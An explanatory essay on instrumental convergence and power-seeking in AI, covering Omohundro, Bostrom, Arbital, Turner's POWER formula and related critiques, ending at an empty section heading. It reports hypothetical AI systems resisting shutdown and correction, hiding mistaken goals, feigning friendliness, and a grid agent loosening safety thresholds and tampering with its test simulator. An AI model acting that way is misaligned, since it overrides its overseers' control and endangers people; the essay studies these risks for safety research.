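# Universal and Goal-Specific Instrumental Strategies, and Why Power-Seeking Matters More

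## Strategies that serve many goals and strategies that serve one

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to use some of the same strategies. An agent here is a person, a company, a computer program or anything else that picks its actions to bring about some result. More energy, money and knowledge will usually help an agent reach its goal, whatever that goal is, and so will staying in working order. Other strategies help with only one goal. Acquiring a machine that bends wire into paperclips, for example, is very useful to an agent that wants paperclips but nearly useless to agents with other goals.

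AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have written mostly about the widely useful strategies because they want to predict what a very capable AI system would probably do when nobody is sure of its goals. Several of these strategies, especially gathering resources, could also bring such a system into conflict with people.

### The terms

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental strategy is a course of action the agent chooses because it helps achieve a final goal. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, gives the example of a donor to a charity for the poor. The donor values people's well-being for its own sake and would stop giving if they learned that the money made nobody better off.

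A universal strategy is an instrumental strategy that helps with nearly all goals in a stated set, in a stated kind of environment. Many authors call such strategies convergent. A goal-specific strategy helps with only one goal or a few similar ones. For example, filling a cup with water helps a person quench their thirst.

A strategy is universal in this sense only relative to a set of goals and an environment. Bending wire is universal if the only goals are making paperclips, coat hangers and bedsprings, but not if the set also includes diamonds, cathedrals and good health. The environment matters as much, since money helps with most human goals in a city but with hardly any on a desert island. Universality is also a matter of degree, with no natural line between universal and goal-specific strategies. A strategy that helps with 95 goals out of 100 is more nearly universal than one that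 helps with 60, and strategies differ in how much they help.

### Three agents and their plans

Suppose three very capable AI agents start with the same computers and the same small workshop. The paperclip maker wants as many paperclips as possible, the diamond maker wants as much diamond as possible, and the benefactor wants people to flourish. Their plans might run as follows.

| Step | Paperclip maker | Diamond maker | Benefactor | Which plans contain it |
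|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay operational | Protect and repair its computers | Protect and repair its computers | Protect and repair its computers | All three |
| Secure energy | Power stations and storage | Power stations and storage | Power stations and storage | All three |
| Transport matter | Roads, ships, pipes | Roads, ships, pipes | Roads, ships, pipes | All three |
| Obtain raw materials | Mostly iron | Mostly carbon | Food, water, building materials | All three, with different materials |
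| Build special equipment | Wire-bending machines | Diamond presses | Clinics and schools | A different step in each |
| Produce the result | Bend wire | Compress carbon | Heal, teach, house | A different step in each |

Plans for different goals share their early steps but not their late ones. The Arbital wiki entry *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with a story about a traveller who finds giant metal pipes on a distant planet, with superconducting cables running across them. She cannot tell whether the builders were making cars or computers, but she can tell that somebody built the thing for a purpose, because a great many purposes require moving material and energy efficiently. Paperclips and diamonds have almost nothing in common, yet the best way to carry power to a paperclip factory is probably also the best way to carry it to a diamond factory.

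The row for raw materials is harder to sort. A diamond may contain no iron, but a diamond press is mostly steel, and so is the frame of a clinic. All three agents therefore have some use for iron ore, though one could not tell this from their final goals alone.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's convergent values

The idea in its present form goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, attributed four natural drives to self-improving systems: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The paper that later writers usually cite came a year later. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to do the following:

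- model their own operation and improve themselves;
- clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which score outcomes numerically;
- approximate rational economic behaviour;
- protect their utility functions from modification, and the systems that measure utility from corruption;
- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

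In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) used his usual example of a robot built to play chess. A better search algorithm would improve every later game, so the robot has reason to rewrite its own software. It also has reason to protect its goal, since a rewrite that altered the goal would spoil every later game. It has reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't play chess while off. And it has reason to acquire more matter and energy, which would help it play, as they would help with almost any goal. Omohundro thought these reasons would apply whether the robot ran on a neural network or a theorem prover, since they come from having a goal and being able to foresee consequences.

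A separate argument supports the tendency towards rational behaviour. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles for ever, burning fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. An agent that can inspect and edit itself has reason to remove such preferences before they waste its resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, later sorted the drives into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

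The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the name that has stuck. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defined the instrumental convergence thesis as the claim that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve what it wants, and that this holds "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, which is a further step. His two ranges correspond to the stated set of goals and the stated environment in the definition of a universal strategy. He discussed five such values:

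- self-preservation, because an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by being around;
- goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals unaltered, because a future self with other goals would work for other things;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and better information lead to better decisions;
- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
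- resource acquisition, because mature technology could turn space, time, matter and free energy to almost any purpose.

Together these come close to describing power, the ability to achieve a range of goals, which later authors have tried to measure formally. Philosophers have since questioned particular items, and Bostrom himself hedged most of them. For instance, an agent with reliable advisers may need little knowledge of its own. An agent may also stop needing some of its cognitive ability, as the sea squirt larva does when it fixes itself permanently to a rock and digests part of its own brain.

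Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower may or may not resist. People don't feel a drive to file tax returns, but filing is a fairly convergent goal in present-day societies because it averts trouble that would interfere with most other goals. It is also an example of a strategy that is universal in one environment and pointless in another. Arbital makes a comparison with airline passengers, who all bought tickets but don't necessarily enjoy buying them. Similarly, a paperclip maker need not value energy itself to build power stations, as long as they are part of the plan that produces the most paperclips.

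Alongside the convergence thesis, Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, even one as odd as counting grains of sand. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, not how hard it would be to build an agent with a given goal. The two theses are now usually discussed together. Häggström (2018) examined them as a single theory in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looking for weaknesses on grounds ranging from moral realism to the messiness of human motives.

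### Best plans that differ but fall in one class

Bostrom's definition leaves room for a strategy that is helpful and still not worth choosing. Arbital's is stricter on this point. Take all the policies open to an agent, a policy being a complete plan of action, and find some simple way to divide them into a class *X* and everything outside *X*. Suppose that an agent has goal number *k*, with utility function *U*ₖ. Its best policy *π*ₖ is the one with the highest expected utility:

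*π*ₖ = argmax over *π* of E[*U*ₖ | *π*]

A class of plans *X* is a convergent strategy if *π*ₖ, the best policy for goal *k*, lies in *X* for the great majority of goals. The best policies can all be different. The paperclip maker's involves wire-bending machines and the diamond maker's does not, but both, like the benefactor's, belong to the class of plans that move matter and energy efficiently.

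Arbital sketches a way to define "the great majority of goals" by counting. The count starts with every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in a simple programming language and keeps those that could serve as utility functions a real agent could compute and plan with. *X* qualifies if, for at least 90% of these functions, the best policies agents could find seem to fall in *X*. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, as Arbital acknowledges, and nobody carries out the count, so the verdict rests on a judgement about how it would come out. The count also weights every function equally, whether or not anyone would ever build an agent with that goal. The result therefore describes the space of possible agents, and forecasting what laboratories will build would require more than that.

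A strategy passes Arbital's test only if it is part of the best policy, not merely if it beats doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but buying it is not part of a good plan if somebody else sells the seat for $400. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reports, then argues against, the view held by Waser and others that trade and cooperation are universal strategies. Trading with people would surely get the paperclip maker more paperclips than doing nothing. But if the paperclip maker were strong enough to take whatever it liked, it might get still more by ignoring property rights, and then trade would fail the test. Trade could pass for a weaker agent whose neighbours can defend themselves, so a claim that trade is universal has to specify the environment.

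### The level of description

Whether a strategy counts as universal also depends on how one describes it. Suppose the paperclip maker builds a factory full of wire-bending machines. The strategy is goal-specific if we describe it as building a wire-bending factory, since neither the diamond maker nor the benefactor will build one. It is universal if we describe it as building productive capacity, since all three agents do that. The broader description covers more plans, so it includes more agents' best plans. Arbital gives the example of mining with pickaxes. For most goals, it is fair to guess that an agent will acquire resources, but not that it will use pickaxes, because a better method very likely exists.

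Any strategy can look universal if it is described loosely enough. Every plan falls under "does something", for example. A class of strategies is informative only if it excludes plans that an agent might seriously have followed. "Acquire more resources" meets this condition because an agent could instead make do forever with what it has, though for most goals that looks worse. Claims this general can be informative without giving much detail about what an agent will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare them to the prediction that a superb chess program will win, which a spectator can make confidently without being able to guess its next move.

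Calling a paperclip factory "productive capacity" does not make it more useful to an agent with a different goal. If the paperclip maker gave everything it had built to a diamond maker, the diamond maker could use the power stations, roads and computers but would scrap the wire-bending machines. So the claim that every agent builds productive capacity is about a type of act, and does not imply that the capacity one agent builds would serve another. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* lists general factories as a probable strategy, on condition that different products share manufacturing steps or that the plant costs so much that several uses must share it. Where neither condition holds, a dedicated factory is likely to make more paperclips for the same money, so the paperclip maker has no reason to prefer a general one.

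### Exceptions

A universal strategy only has to serve nearly all goals, so a few easily constructed counterexamples do not refute it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that if an agent's goal is to play good chess, and an agent that is off plays no chess, then it should try to avoid shutdown. This argument for self-protection depends on shutdown preventing the agent from achieving its goal. An agent whose final goal is simply to be off achieves that goal when it is shut down, so the argument gives it no reason to protect itself. Other universal strategies on Bostrom's list may still be useful to it. If people keep switching it back on, it has reason to acquire whatever knowledge or resources would make the next shutdown permanent.

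The benefactor, a less exotic example, has reason to stay operational only while it expects people to do better with it than without it. If a more competent successor with the same goal were ready to take over its computers, the benefactor would serve that goal better by stepping aside.

Goal preservation also has exceptions. Omohundro described one from game theory, which he credited to Carl Shulman. An agent may benefit from adding a preference for retaliation to its utility function, even when retaliating would harm the agent itself, and letting its rivals see the change. The threat of retaliation then becomes credible and deters them.

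Other exceptions come from what the goal itself forbids. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives as examples the goals of using as few resources as possible and of being as unintelligent as possible, either of which would limit an AI system's growth. An agent that wants paperclips made without superconductors will not run superconducting cables to its factory, however useful they would be to the diamond maker. According to Arbital, an agent would also gather only the minimum of resources if its goal were achievable with bounded effort in a bounded region and its utility function penalized large effects on the world. Both conditions are needed. Bostrom showed that a modest target is not enough by itself, using the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can become more certain that there are 32 and that each meets the specification by recounting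 them and then building better instruments to count with. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent still has a reason to acquire more resources as long as doing so has no downside for it and no other action would serve its goal better.

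## Why strategies shared by many goals are the greater worry

The designers of an AI system may not know what final goal it has acquired. If everything the system did depended on that goal, they could predict very little about it. But nearly all goals favour the same few universal strategies, so designers can expect those strategies whatever the goal turns out to be. The argument for worrying mainly about them has five steps:

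1. Designers may not know which final goal a very capable AI system has acquired.
2. Such a system will tend to do what serves its goal, whatever the goal is.
3. Some strategies, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, serve nearly all the goals it might have.
4. A very capable system that follows these strategies for the sake of a mistaken goal endangers people.
5. Therefore many different design errors would lead to the same dangerous behaviour.

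The argument's central prediction, as the philosopher Tarsney describes it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), is that someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still say something about its instrumental goals, provided the agent is at least minimally rational in choosing means. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compare AI systems to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. They conclude that if a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, doesn't care about people, the danger it poses hardly depends on the details of its goal. The argument fails if agents don't reliably act on what is useful to them, and philosophers dispute whether they do.

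In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives several reasons why designers might not know a system's goal, then questions how much those reasons prove. Nobody can write down human values precisely, so developers often reward a system for something easier to measure. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A goal that works in training can also lead to odd behaviour elsewhere. Another agent learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers may miss such errors because the inner workings of advanced systems are hard to interpret, and because a system with a mistaken goal may have reason to hide it.

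Some errors of this kind are harmless, such as Thorstad's example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He argues that disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to shape what happens to them, would require a much larger error. The system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that a feasible amount of it outweighed that harm. Many of the known errors involve very simple systems, and he doubts that more capable ones would go so badly wrong. The argument therefore covers many design errors, but only those large enough to leave the system willing to harm people to achieve its goal.

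### A thousand possible goals

An example with invented numbers shows how much the distinction between universal and goal-specific strategies can matter. Suppose a system might have acquired any of 1,000 goals, all equally likely. Only one of them would lead it to drain a particular lake, while 900 would lead it to take over power stations that people depend on. The system then has a 0.1% chance of draining the lake and a 90% chance of taking over the power stations. If its designers could guard only one, they would do better to guard the power stations.

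Learning more about the goal may not change this forecast much. Suppose the designers rule out 500 of the goals, including 450 of those that lead to the power stations. Of the remaining 500 goals, 450 lead there, so the chance of losing the power stations is still 90%. The chance of a drained lake has either fallen to zero or doubled to 0.2%. To lower the 90% chance, the designers would have to learn something that separates the 900 dangerous goals from the other 100, or train the system so that it probably acquires one of the 100. If training raised the combined probability of those 100 goals to 80%, the chance of losing the power stations would fall to 20%.

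The equal probabilities represent ignorance. Tarsney likewise models ignorance by imagining an agent with randomly generated final goals, so that the model favours no outcome in advance. Neither the equal probabilities nor Arbital's equal weighting of utility functions is a forecast of which goals training will produce.

Designers may not be able to prevent power-seeking just by avoiding goals that look dangerous. Alex Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), considers an AI system whose only objective is to solve a mathematical conjecture. The thesis accepts that designers would surely not choose such a narrow objective, but argues that the example is not special, because most objectives are best served by gaining power and resources. If so, choosing a broader, more sensible-looking objective might change what the system finally produced without changing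 how it gathered resources.

### How power makes a mistake worse

Many universal strategies are ways of gaining power, as Tarsney points out. This makes them more worrying, because the more power an agent has, the more harm a mistaken goal can do. An agent that makes paperclips in one workshop can waste a few spools of wire. If the same agent controlled a country's mines and power stations, it could leave people without steel or electricity.

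A powerful system can also prevent people from correcting the mistake. The workshop's owner can switch the paperclip maker off or change its goal, but the paperclip maker has reason to resist both if it can. Turner's thesis argues that a system smarter than any human would prepare for attempts to shut it off, since even humans have thought of doing so. According to Arbital, such a system might also build other agents with the same goal, keep its programmers from learning facts that would lead them to change it, and pretend to be friendly.

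Forbidding each way of resisting shutdown separately may not work. Arbital gives the example of programmers who add a term to a system's utility function that gives value to having an off-switch. The system might keep its own switch but build successors that have none. If the programmers block the system's best plan, it still has a reason to avoid shutdown and can turn to the next-best plan, which may be very similar. A more capable system also has more plans to choose from.

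According to Tarsney, a superhuman agent that pursues power could cause a catastrophe in several ways. Its success might leave humanity disempowered, which some people would count as a catastrophe in itself. The agent might use its power to achieve a disastrous final goal, such as turning all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. Or the best way to gain power might be to kill or enslave anyone who could threaten it later. Competition for scarce resources could bring the agent into conflict with people, and it wouldn't need to hate them in any of these cases. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, because it's unclear whether removing an unwanted tendency from an AI system will be difficult.

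### What gathering resources reveals about a goal

The benefactor, which wants people to flourish, would gather resources too. Arbital gives the example of a well-meaning superintelligence trying to build a flourishing civilisation across many galaxies. With a little more energy, it could make the civilisation slightly larger and its people's lives slightly longer and happier. Seeing an agent build power stations is therefore little evidence of whether its goal is good or bad.

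Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a rough measure of how little. Suppose an observer thinks a system equally likely to have a good goal or a mistaken one. Suppose also that 90% of systems with good goals would gather resources, as would 95% of those with mistaken goals. If the observer sees the system gathering resources, the probability that its goal is mistaken becomes

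0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51.

The observation has raised it from 50% to about 51%. These numbers are also invented, but the change will be small whenever both kinds of system are about equally likely to gather resources.

Nearly all goals lead to universal strategies, so these strategies are easy to predict but reveal little about an agent's particular goal. Goal-specific strategies reveal much more. For example, few goals other than making paperclips call for a shed full of wire-bending machines. But goal-specific strategies tend to come late in a plan. By the time the paperclip maker builds those machines, it may already control the mines and power stations.

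How an agent gathers resources can be better evidence of its goal than the fact that it gathers them. Arbital gives the example of someone who values a particular oak tree and so won't cut it down for wood, even if most other goals would favour cutting it down. Similarly, an agent with a good goal that needed timber would presumably spare a forest that a town depended on. But an agent with a mistaken goal might spare the forest too, if cutting it down would prompt people to switch the agent off. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to avoid alarming anyone until people can no longer stop it. If they are right, good behaviour is weaker evidence of a good goal while people can still intervene.

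### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Before writing his thesis, Turner proposed that the incentive to gain power explains most of the danger from mistaken goals. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, posted as TurnTrout (2020), he wrote that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". An optimal policy is the best policy for a given reward function, which describes a goal numerically. Turner called a reward function aligned if all its optimal policies do what people want, counting only policies that stay optimal as the agent gives more weight to the future. A catastrophe, in his sense, destroys people's ability to get what they want, though it need not be the worst thing that could happen.

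Turner derived the conjecture from two claims. The first is that humanity's long-term prospects remain reasonably good as long as people control the future. The second is that, realistically, an agent has reason to take that control from people only to gain power for its own goal. If both are true, people could usually recover from what an agent with a mistaken goal did, as long as that goal gave it no reason to seek power.

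Turner accepted that human values are complicated and fragile. If an AI system served nearly all of them but ignored people's dislike of boredom, it might make them repeat a single experience forever. But he thought people's ability to achieve what they value was much less fragile. With energy, resources, time and competence, they can build a better future after many kinds of loss. Much of what they care about also adds up across places and times, so a disaster in one place does not stop them from improving life elsewhere.

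Suppose a city uses an AI system to plant its parks and mistakenly rewards it only for planting yellow flowers. The parks would be dull for a year, and then the gardeners could replant them. If the system also took over the water supply and locked the gardeners out to protect its flowers, the same mistake would be far more serious and harder to undo.

Losing power harms people for much the same reason that gaining it helps a paperclip maker, since nearly everything either wants requires some power. Turner quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who drew a hopeful conclusion from this. Christiano thought that if AI systems could pursue widely useful strategies effectively on people's behalf, that alone would be good news for safety, because most catastrophic scenarios involve AI systems failing to do so. If they succeeded, people would hold the resources and could use them for whatever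 they valued.

The conjecture describes a tendency, and Turner named several exceptions. A goal best served by doing nothing is unaligned but need not cause a catastrophe. A goal of harming people would cause one, but not because of an incentive to seek power. An AI system might also cause one by mismanaging a power grid and setting off a nuclear war. The conjecture concerns a single capable agent acting in the real world or a similarly complex environment, so a harmless tic-tac-toe program is not a counterexample.

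Joe Collman, commenting on Turner's post, pointed out that the wording is also weaker than it sounds. People teleported to the Moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but that doesn't mean they would survive if they had it. Similarly, power-seeking could be the usual reason mistaken goals lead to catastrophe, and removing it might still leave other dangers. Collman took Turner to be making the stronger claim that, apart from goals of causing harm, whenever an optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. Turner's informal argument makes this plausible for many goals, but a single goal whose optimal policy is catastrophic for some other reason would refute it.

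### Harm by goal-specific means

Thorstad quotes a hypothetical case from *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature and identified millions of untested compounds that might work. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test the compounds on everyone, because that is the fastest way to find a cure.

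Inducing tumours is a goal-specific strategy. Neither the paperclip maker nor the diamond maker has any use for it, and designers who looked only for universal strategies would not have predicted it. Russell's case therefore counts against the view that only universal strategies matter.

A defender of that view can reply that the plan also requires a great deal of power. To give everyone tumours within weeks, the system would have to produce whatever causes them, expose people who would refuse it, and keep governments from stopping it. If it could use only one hospital's equipment and could not gain more control, it could harm only that hospital's patients. Preventing the system from gaining power would therefore prevent most of the harm, even if its designers had never thought of tumours.

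This reply works better for another well-known example than for the tumours, which would harm people however the system obtained the means to induce them. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) considers an AI system that is trained to maximise the number of smiling humans and discovers that filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of them would satisfy its specification even better. The pictures themselves would not be catastrophic, but the best way to make so many might be to dismantle large parts of the Earth. A paperclip maker might do the same, so most of the harm in this example comes from a shared strategy.

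Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent system would interpret its instructions so crudely. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours. Its answer was no, because it would aim to save lives and prevent suffering. This is evidence that the model could recognise a bad interpretation of a request, but weaker evidence about what a system would do with real resources and a goal acquired in training. A system can understand what people want without having that as its goal.

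Even if large-scale harm requires power, an AI system need not have sought that power, because people may simply give it control. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on keeping outages rare and on passing periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down equipment when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Outages become rarer for a while, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The agent tampers with the simulator because passing the tests earns reward, even though the tampering resembles an attempt to escape supervision.

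The example illustrates a mathematical result that does not assume power-seeking. Marklund and colleagues consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They count an agent's performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold. They place the threshold no higher than the best that a policy could do with no knowledge of the world or of what the designers want. Under the conditions of their theorem, an agent that finds the best policy for its objective can stay above the threshold only if

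*I*(*R*; *S*) ≥ *D* / *p*.

*R* is what the designers want, and *S* is the objective they give the agent. *I*(*R*; *S*) is the number of bits of information *S* contains about *R*. *D* grows as the threshold rises above the performance an agent would achieve by expertly pursuing an arbitrary objective. A capable agent that tried to bring about a given outcome would succeed with some probability, averaged over the environments it might face, and *p* is the highest such average across all outcomes.

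When *p* is small, the agent may be unable to bring about any given safe outcome, so its objective has to identify many safe outcomes. Marklund and colleagues' rough guess for the coding agent is that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. They therefore think designers could not specify a safe objective in advance.

This result also shows a limit of the thousand-goal calculation. Draining the lake had a 0.1% chance because only one goal led to it. If each of the other 999 goals led to a different hazard, the system would be certain to cause one of the thousand, but nobody could predict which. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually correct a particular failure once they have found it, but cannot list every possible failure in advance. Goal-specific hazards could therefore be very dangerous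 together, even though each is unlikely. Universal strategies are still easier to predict and prepare for.

The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Both versions also assume that designers finalise the objective before the agent learns about its environment. The authors suggest that designers might do better by correcting the objective as they watch the agent work, or by having the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

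The reply to Russell is partly right, because a system needs considerable abilities to cause a catastrophe with either kind of strategy. Marklund and colleagues observe that a grid agent acting at random would struggle even to get a software change accepted. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that optimises its objective less strongly can do better than one acting without any knowledge. Limiting a system's abilities may therefore protect people from both universal and goal-specific strategies. In the grid example, stopping the agent from gaining more power would not be enough, because the electricity company has already given it access to the code that sets the safety thresholds.

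## How power is measured and why the measure depends on values

A cabinet minister clearly has more power than a prisoner, but closer comparisons depend on which goals one counts. A shed full of wire-bending machines is more useful than a modest sum of money for making paperclips, but less useful for most other goals. Omohundro and Bostrom did not need to make such comparisons because, as Tarsney observes, power has little explicit role in their papers. Later researchers who treated gaining power as a universal strategy needed a definition of it.

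"Power" has at least three senses. It can mean an agent's ability to achieve the goals it has, and in that sense the shed makes a paperclip maker powerful. It can mean the agent's average ability across all the goals it might have. The shed then adds little, because its machines are useful for few goals. Or it can mean the number of outcomes the agent could bring about, whether or not anyone would want them. The shed may add a lot of power in this sense if its machines can bend wire into thousands of shapes.

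### Counting outcomes without goals

The best-known measure that leaves goals out is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect the state of the world a fixed number of steps later:

empowerment over *n* steps = max *I*(*A*; *S*ₙ)

*A* is what the agent does and *S*ₙ is the state *n* steps later. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so an agent that can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment. If an agent's actions have no effect, it has 0 bits, even if the world changes around it.

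Researchers can calculate empowerment from the structure of an environment, without knowing what anyone wants. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite earlier work in which artificial agents that maximised a person's empowerment behaved helpfully, while agents that minimised it behaved like adversaries. But they think empowerment mismeasures how much control an agent has over its future.

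One fault comes from the fixed number of steps. For example, suppose a courier starting at the depot must go to one of two villages and return on the next step. After an odd number of steps, the courier could be in either village, which gives 1 bit. After an even number, the courier will be at the depot, which gives 0 bits. The result keeps alternating as the number of steps increases, so it never settles on a long-run value.

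Empowerment can also miss choices that an agent makes along the way. Suppose a traveller takes either the coast road or the mountain road and then settles for good in a northern or a southern town. In one country, the coast road leads only to the northern town and the mountain road only to the southern one. In another, both roads lead to both towns. The traveller has 1 bit of empowerment in either country, because after any number of steps there are exactly two places they could be. But only the second country suits someone who wants to see the coast and live in the south.

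Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could be adjusted to handle such cases, perhaps by measuring how actions affect the whole path instead of a single later state. But an adjusted version would still count all distinguishable outcomes alike. Taken by itself, a choice among 1,024 wallpapers for a hospital room gives 10 bits, while a choice to accept or refuse an operation gives 1 bit. Few patients would give up the choice about the operation to get the choice of wallpaper. Using a measure that ignores goals therefore still involves a value judgment, because it amounts to assuming that every outcome is equally worth being able to reach.

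### Averaging over goals

Turner and colleagues define power as an average over goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function *R* gives each state a number. The agent discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. *V*(*s*, *R*) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards the agent can earn from state *s*, so it measures how well it can pursue the goal *R* from there.

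The formula first averages this best value over a goal distribution, which gives each reward function a probability. The agent chooses the best policy for each reward function before the values are averaged, so it does not need a single plan that serves every goal. The average therefore measures how ready the agent is to pursue whichever goal it turns out to have.

The average has two defects as a measure of control. It includes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer do anything about, so the formula subtracts *R*(*s*). It also grows without limit as *γ* approaches 1, simply because the agent is adding up more and more rewards. From the next step onwards, the discount factors add up to *γ* + *γ*² + *γ*³ + … = *γ* / (1 − *γ*). Dividing by this sum turns the total into a weighted average reward per step. The result, which the paper prints in capitals, is

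POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)],

where E is the average over the goal distribution.

The paper's example compares a dead end, which the agent can never leave, with a state that offers a choice. Suppose each state's reward is between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and independent of the other states' rewards. In the dead end, the agent collects the same reward *R* forever, for a total of *R* / (1 − *γ*). Subtracting the present reward leaves *γR* / (1 − *γ*), and rescaling leaves *R*. The average of *R* is 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2.

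In the other state, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. For each reward function it settles in whichever of the two pays more, so the rescaled value is the larger of two random rewards. The larger one is below *x* with probability *x*², and its average is therefore

∫₀¹ *x* · 2*x* d*x* = 2/3.

The state with a choice has a POWER of 2/3. Without the subtraction and rescaling, the two states would score 5 and 6.5 at *γ* = 0.9 but 50 and 66.5 at *γ* = 0.99, even though the agent has the same choices at both values of *γ*.

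An option adds less to POWER if the agent can use it only part of the time. The paper includes a state where the agent can stay, or visit a neighbour that it must leave on the next step. The state's POWER falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as *γ* rises towards 1, because the agent can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step. The formula also gives the traveller more POWER in the country where each road leads to both towns. With random rewards of the same kind for roads and towns, and *γ* = 0.5, the traveller's POWER is about 0.67 there, compared with 0.62 in the country where each road leads to one town.

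Under the paper's definition, one action is more power-seeking than another if it leads on average to states with at least as much POWER. The definition compares the actions' results, regardless of the agent's motives.

The formula assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, which can exaggerate its power. For example, it would be odd to say that someone has the power to win the lottery just because one of the policies open to them includes buying the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore propose a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, a state has an astronomical number of actions, of which one leads to a first prize, one to a second prize and all the rest to a third. With the same random rewards, a perfect planner has a POWER of 3/4 there, the average of the largest of three draws, compared with 2/3 in a state with two outcomes that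 are easy to reach. An agent that doesn't know the two rare actions has only 1/2 in the state with three prizes, so the state with two outcomes gives it more power.

### How the ranking reverses

The scores of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on the goal distribution. If the distribution contains only one goal, which gives a reward of 1 in the dead end and 0 everywhere else, the dead end has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. The state with a choice has a POWER of 0, because the agent cannot reach the dead end from there. Turner and colleagues point out this reversal before proving that states with more options have more POWER under most goals, in a sense that they define.

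A smaller case shows how the ranking depends on the weights. An agent can reach *x* or *y* from position A, but only *z* from position B, and it stays wherever it arrives. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for one of the three outcomes and 0 for the others. The POWER of a position is then the total weight on the outcomes the agent can reach from it.

| Goals counted | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
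| Only *x* or *y* | 1 | 0 |
| *x*, *y* and *z* equally | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| *z* 80%, *x* and *y* 20% together | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Only *z* | 0 | 1 |
| None (empowerment) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A has twice as many options as B in every row, but it has more POWER only if more than half the weight is on *x* and *y*.

Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose a closer look shows that *z* is eight different outcomes, and an agent at B could choose among them. With ten outcomes weighted equally, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.8, as if 80% of the weight had been on *z*. The scores change because the description is more detailed, even though nobody's wishes have changed. Empowerment also depends on how the outcomes are divided, and would now give B 3 bits.

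The size of the rewards matters as well as their probability. If 5% of the weight is on wanting *z*, but the reward for reaching it is 100 instead of 1, B scores 5 and A scores 0.95. One rare goal with a large enough reward can determine which option scores higher, so anyone who averages over goals has to put their rewards on a common scale first.

### Changes that matter to almost anyone

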